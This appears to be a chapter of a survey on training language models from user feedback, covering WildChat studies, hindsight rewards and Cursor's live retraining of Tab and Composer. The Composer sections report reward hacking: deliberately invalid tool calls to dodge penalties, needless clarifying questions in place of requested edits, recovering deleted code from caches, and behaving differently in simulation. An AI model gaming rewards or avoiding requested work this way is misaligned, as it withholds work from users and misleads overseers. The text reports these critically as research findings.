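A complaint is less ambiguous than silence and may also explain what went wrong. Most research on such messages uses two public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare chatbots.

Liu and colleagues distinguish praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its type. The language model GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It found only 36% of the feedback messages in fully labelled conversations, and only 61% of the messages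 it flagged were feedback.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for WildChat alone. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations and found feedback in the second message of 30. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages and classified about 45% of follow-ups as either praise or new attempts at the same request. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another language model and classified 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

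The definitions probably explain much of this difference, since "make it longer" could count as a complaint or as the next step. All three studies found that praise is rare. None of these shares measures satisfaction, because a user who leaves after the first answer may be satisfied or frustrated.

Some clear feedback also favours the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with improper requests. Peng and colleagues trained a reward estimator on about 186,000 answers, labelled according to the user's next message. They corrected 572 labels where the user had complained about a justified refusal.

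With these corrections, the estimator ranked a refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of tests, compared with 28.5% without them. So 0.3% of the labels largely determined how it ranked refusals. The corrections also reduced its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should rank the helpful answer higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

A larger version of the estimator scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch models that are misled by style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On a broader benchmark it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. A language model assigned all the labels after reading both the answer and the user's reaction, so some of the estimator's accuracy may come from that model's own assessment of the answers. Repeating the labelling without the reactions would show how much the reactions contributed.

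### Separating the user's contribution from the rewriting

A complaint does not contain a better answer, so several methods have a language model write one. This complicates evaluation, since the new answer may be better simply because a better model wrote it.

To control for this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write replacements for answers that users had complained about. In one version they gave it the old answer and the complaint, and in the other they gave it only the original question. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with new answers of one kind or the other.

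Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, revise its own answers using users' follow-up messages, instead of having a stronger model write the revisions. They then trained Llama to prefer the revision to the original. In their control, Llama answered again without seeing its first attempt or the user's feedback.

The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The last two rows give win rates in percent, first against ChatGPT's logged answers and then on AlpacaEval, a standard test of open-ended answers.

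| Model and test | Before training | New answers without feedback | New answers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |
| Llama, against ChatGPT | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |

Most of the gains came from new answers written without the users' feedback. These answers account for 2.68 points of Mistral's 3.23-point gain on MT-Bench and 13.8 points of Llama's 14.3-point gain on AlpacaEval. Vicuna is an exception on MT-Bench, where feedback contributed 0.48 points of its 0.77-point gain. Feedback also added 5.7 points to Llama's win rate against ChatGPT in a test that took each user's earlier preferences into account.

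Models trained on answers written with feedback did worse on WildBench than models trained on answers written without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often reveal wishes missing from the original request. For example, a user might ask for a plot and then for a label on its y-axis. A model trained to add the label straight away learns to do more than people ask, which may make its answers worse when the request is already detailed.

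Llama's improvement also relied on judgements from outside the log. Jin and colleagues used a conventional reward model to discard poor revisions. The win rate against ChatGPT rose by 23.4 points in their best configuration with this filter, but by only 2.5 points without it. They also replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with Llama's, so the users' complaints were about answers no longer in the data.

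Ten participants preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, but comparing these two models does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of retraining in general. The study also reports that accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% in an experiment with simulated users, who pointed to steps that human annotators had marked as wrong.

### Learning from hindsight

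Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their model calculates the probability of each token in the logged answer twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message $\mathbf{o}$ added to the prompt. The difference serves as the token's reward:

$$A_j = \log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{o},\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{j-1}) - \log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{j-1})$$

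Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects that the answer should have been one word. Adding the objection to the prompt makes the words after "YES" less probable. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its reward is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The method turns an ordinary remark into token rewards like those in the map parser experiment, without asking the user to mark anything. An unrelated next message hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

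The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected for containing feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When the model was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were about half as large, and its score on difficult mathematics and programming prompts fell slightly.

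These gains did not come from a stronger model writing the answers or from imitating the logged answers. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate the logged answers, many of them from older models, its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 37.9% to 18.9%. The logs contained no propensities, so the method could not correct for the answers having come from other models.

### A correction for everyone or a wish for one occasion

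Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, applied the same hindsight method to 15,000 other WildChat examples, and the model got worse. Their setup differed in several ways; for example, they updated only a small set of added parameters. They attribute the failure to treating each follow-up message as a single lesson when it may combine several kinds of remark.

They therefore had the model split each message into separate points and compare these with the original request. For example, if the original request was for a short explanation, a point that corrects a fact or complains about length is a required change, because every good answer would have to satisfy it. A request for an analogy from the kitchen is optional, and a request for an unrelated poem is unusable because it contains no information about the explanation. Of the points extracted from real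 conversations, 19% were required changes, 43% were optional and 38% were unusable.

The hindsight method trains the model to make required changes by default. A second set of parameters learns from the optional changes. For each new answer, it determines whether such a change would suit the occasion, and if so, the model revises the answer once. The next table shows the results for the Qwen model.

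| What the model learned from | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Whole follow-up messages | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| Required and optional changes, both as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Required changes only | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| Required changes as defaults, optional ones case by case | 86.4 | 47.7 |

Turning optional wishes into defaults removed nearly all of the gain, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation of their losses on WildBench. The model did all the sorting without help from a stronger model. Part of the improvement in the last row may come from the chance to revise, but the model trained only on required changes improved without that chance.

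### Rich source or noisy source

The case for these logs rests partly on quantity. Even by the lowest estimate, 17% of follow-ups in WildChat contain a complaint, whereas hearts at Meta are far rarer. Words also carry more information than a rating. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much more by inserting errors into good answers and asking language models to repair them. The small Qwen model repaired the following shares:

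| Feedback | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% |

On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because they used language models as judges. In real cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, a judge model chose that answer 54% of the time for the small model and 34% of the time for the large model. Judges tended to miss errors that models could not find without help, and to favour changes of style.

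This may explain why the reward model in Liu and colleagues' study seldom preferred answers written with feedback. In one comparison it preferred them 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, and 48% when the complaint was included. The explanation is less convincing for the losses on WildBench, where the trained models answered new questions and the judge did not have to spot a particular repair.

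The evidence from real complaints is also weak. The automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). It also judged both answers against the complaint, although only one had been written with access to it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that the feedback helps to repair the answer it refers to, but they did not train a model on it, so they did not show that it improves answers for other users.

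Feedback from one user applies to others only if they would want the same change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter feedback, and it classified only 48% of real feedback as relevant to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone who gets a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan one has not shown that the first recipe was bad. Such requests could still help an assistant that adapts to each user.

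The feedback must also be specific enough to act on. Li and colleagues used a language model to assess the first piece of feedback in each conversation. It rated 50% of the real feedback as fully usable, compared with 97% of the feedback from simulated users. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what an operator would gain from the same number of real messages.

Finally, the number of people giving feedback matters. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten users who supplied the same amount of data, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users produced a better reward estimator. A log in which a few people write most of the complaints is therefore less useful than a log of the same size from many people. Adding more users still leaves out the views of those who never complain.

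## Cursor: retraining on accepted and rejected code within hours

Whenever the code editor Cursor suggests a change, the programmer either accepts it or carries on typing, so feedback requires no extra effort. Cursor's developers have published two accounts of training on such reactions. The first, from September 2025, is about Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The second, from March 2026, is about Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. In both cases, the company deals with the bias of old logs by replacing the deployed model so often that its data hardly have time to become outdated. (By the end of November 2026, Cursor had become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

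### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that it is sometimes impossible to tell from the code on the screen what the programmer will do next. Any suggestion would then probably be a distraction, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

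One solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, GitHub Copilot scored each situation with a small model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues think the score predicted how likely the user was to accept a suggestion. JetBrains, which also makes programming tools, describes separate filters in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026).

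Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make this decision. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if $p$ is above 25%. At exactly 25%, the reward for one accepted suggestion offsets the penalties for three rejected ones. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and Tab would show fewer suggestions.

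The simplified reward favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance would earn 0.70 on average, while a whole function with a 40% chance would earn 0.15, although the function would save much more typing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

### Why the update needs fresh data

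Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, the same kind of update used in the online translation experiments. This update is correct on average only if the current model produced the outputs. After a single update, the stored suggestions come from the previous version of the model.

Suppose Tab can make two suggestions, A and B, in one situation. Users accept A 30% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.05 and 0.35. The current version shows A in 900 of 1,000 cases and B in 100, so the total rewards in the log are 45 for A and 35 for B. The first update correctly makes B more probable. But if training continues on the same log without correction, the probabilities converge to values proportional to these totals, and A remains more probable than B, at 56%.

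If the developers instead deploy a new version once it shows A and B equally often, 1,000 new cases give total rewards of 25 for A and 175 for B, and the next update moves the model further towards B. Importance weights could correct the old log for the same bias, but Cursor prefers to collect new data. Releasing a new version and gathering its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. At 400 million requests a day, each round covers about 25 to 33 million requests.

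New data do not show how users would have responded to a suggestion when Tab made none. If Tab almost never makes a suggestion in some situation, it gets few chances to learn that users would now welcome one. The data also leave out many users because, according to Slack's listing for the Cursor app, the company does not train on data from people who have turned on Privacy Mode.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

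The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

The benefit was therefore mainly fewer interruptions. Cursor does not publish the acceptance rate itself, but JetBrains reports about 30% for its own completions. At that rate, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old version and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new version would have made 79 suggestions, and users would have accepted 30 and rejected 49.

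These are a company's figures about its own product. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the uncertainty, or how they compared the two versions, so the improvement may partly reflect other changes. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because programmers often accept code first and check it later, as the JetBrains paper notes.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a version without Copilot's separate completion model. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45%, and the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 18.99%. Both changes were statistically significant, and the paper reports confidence intervals. These measures are harder to inflate than an acceptance rate, which can rise simply because a model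 makes fewer suggestions.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is much larger than Tab, and it reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. Most of its training happens in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is easier to simulate than the programmer, so they added a stage of training on live use.

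Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own programming work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says these tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Cursor also has smaller tests for particular model behaviors, such as editing code when the user only asked a question.

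In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues again leave out sample sizes and uncertainty, and do not say whether the percentages are relative changes.

Cursor has so many users that chance is probably not the main concern. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring this to 81.8%, a difference that a test with about 8,000 independent edits per group would usually detect. Detecting a fall in dissatisfied messages from 10% to 9.7% would take about 150,000 messages per group. It is harder to tell whether the agent became more useful, particularly because Composer had learned to avoid penalties in two ways that did not help users.

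### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a task has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt gets an average reward of −0.4, so training makes real attempts less probable. Training doesn't make broken calls less probable, because the examples that contain them are missing from the data, so probability can shift from real attempts to broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

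Even then, one bad tool call among hundreds may hardly affect the reward for a whole session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method for simulated training. The developers insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the error occurred. They then train the model without the hint towards the probabilities it produces with the hint. This resembles learning in hindsight from users' follow-up messages, except that the developers supply the hint.

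In the second case, the examples were in the data but the reward was wrong. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't favor editing strongly enough to keep Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

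Cursor has not published the formula, but a reward of −1 for bad edits and 0 for good ones would favour questions over edits. An edit with a 90% chance of being right would receive −0.1 on average, while a question would receive 0. Tab also receives 0 for doing nothing, which is sensible because the user has not asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for work, so the reward should penalise avoiding it.

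This problem may also have contributed to the 2.28% improvement in the live comparison. If Composer attempted only safe edits, users would keep a larger share of them even if it completed less work. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many edits each version made, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any mistake in collecting data or calculating rewards. But they argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, whereas cheating in a simulation just produces a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

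The reward may not capture what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not. Users may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but Cursor had thrown away the example. A user who was asked a needless question had no edit to undo. Cursor says it found this second problem by monitoring the model's behaviour.

Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulations. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor asked the model to rebuild features that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct missing code. There were no users to report these workarounds, and Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools.

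One advantage of live training is that real users cannot reward a trick that works only in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and use tricks there that they do not use in production.

However, users can reward other kinds of bad behaviour, as they did when Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye for no reason. Programmers can spot mistakes more easily than most chat users because faulty code often fails, but it may fail too late to affect the feedback. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for errors that users notice quickly and that its log records.

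### What fresh data cost

In the interview, Cassano called live training "pretty inefficient" because expensive processors sit idle while Cursor waits for new data. A five-hour cycle allows four or five updates a day. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, said a step in simulated training takes 5 to 15 minutes, which allows roughly 100 to 290 steps a day.

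Training in a simulation can also compare 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, but a real request normally produces only one. Failed attempts in the product waste users' time, not just computing time, so the model must already be good before live training can begin.

Cursor tolerates slightly outdated data in its simulations to keep the processors busy. It limits how outdated the data gets by sending only the changes in the model's weights to the machines that generate new attempts. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, these changes total a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters.

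Correcting an old log requires much less infrastructure than releasing a new version for each update. The operator has to store propensities, but it can make many updates from the same data. This might work for Tab's short suggestions. For an agent, the importance weights quickly become useless, because each is a product over all the tokens in a session, which can run to hundreds of thousands according to Cursor. Jackson and colleagues also expect old data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

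Frequent model replacement suits operators with many users, quick reactions and an inexpensive way to test and release models. Few have as much traffic as Cursor. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy had just over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 completion requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. Tab receives that many in ten minutes. Cursor's resources have also grown since these accounts were written. After SpaceX bought the company, Cursor announced that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

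### A cheaper source of corrections

Tencent used its smaller log without constant redeployment. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the code that users finally left where CodeBuddy had made a suggestion. They used a language model to cut this code down to the part that a single suggestion should have contained, then trained on it with ordinary supervised learning.

When a user rejects a suggestion and writes something else, the log contains a better answer as well as a rejection. The training target can be the user's code instead of the old model's output, so the method needs neither propensities nor data from the latest version of the model. If the user accepts a suggestion unchanged, however, the target is the model's own output. Dong and colleagues also warn that the final code may be a temporary workaround.

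The training set had 50,000 examples, including about one empty example for every ten with code, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. More empty examples made it suggest code too rarely. Over five months of improvements to the method, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. As with Tab, useful output rose much less, with the model's share of all code going from 35.2% to 38.3%. The study compares successive months rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed.

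Supervised training still needs some new data. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from users with older versions of their programming environment. The researchers' industry partner thought the model, trained on older data, was less suited to newer software. But such changes happen over months, so they do not require a new model every few hours.

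### Open versions and similar systems

Other developers have adopted parts of Cursor's approach. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, uses feedback from its product to decide what to change in the next training run. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents an open framework for updating agents while people use them, based on users' replies and corrections and on tool output.

The closest open reproduction of Tab is RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Its developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to record a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed the Tab key and as rejected if the user did something else or waited ten seconds.

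The RLinf team did not have enough users to train on accepted and rejected suggestions, so they used a language model to score the suggestions instead. After training on 3,000 examples, a small Qwen model's average score on new examples rose from 4.532 to 6.897 out of 10. A version about 20 times its size scored 6.545. But a language model also gave the test scores, so the small model may have learned to write suggestions that language models score highly rather than ones programmers would accept. The experiment shows that RLinf's training software works, but it does not independently confirm Cursor's results with real users.
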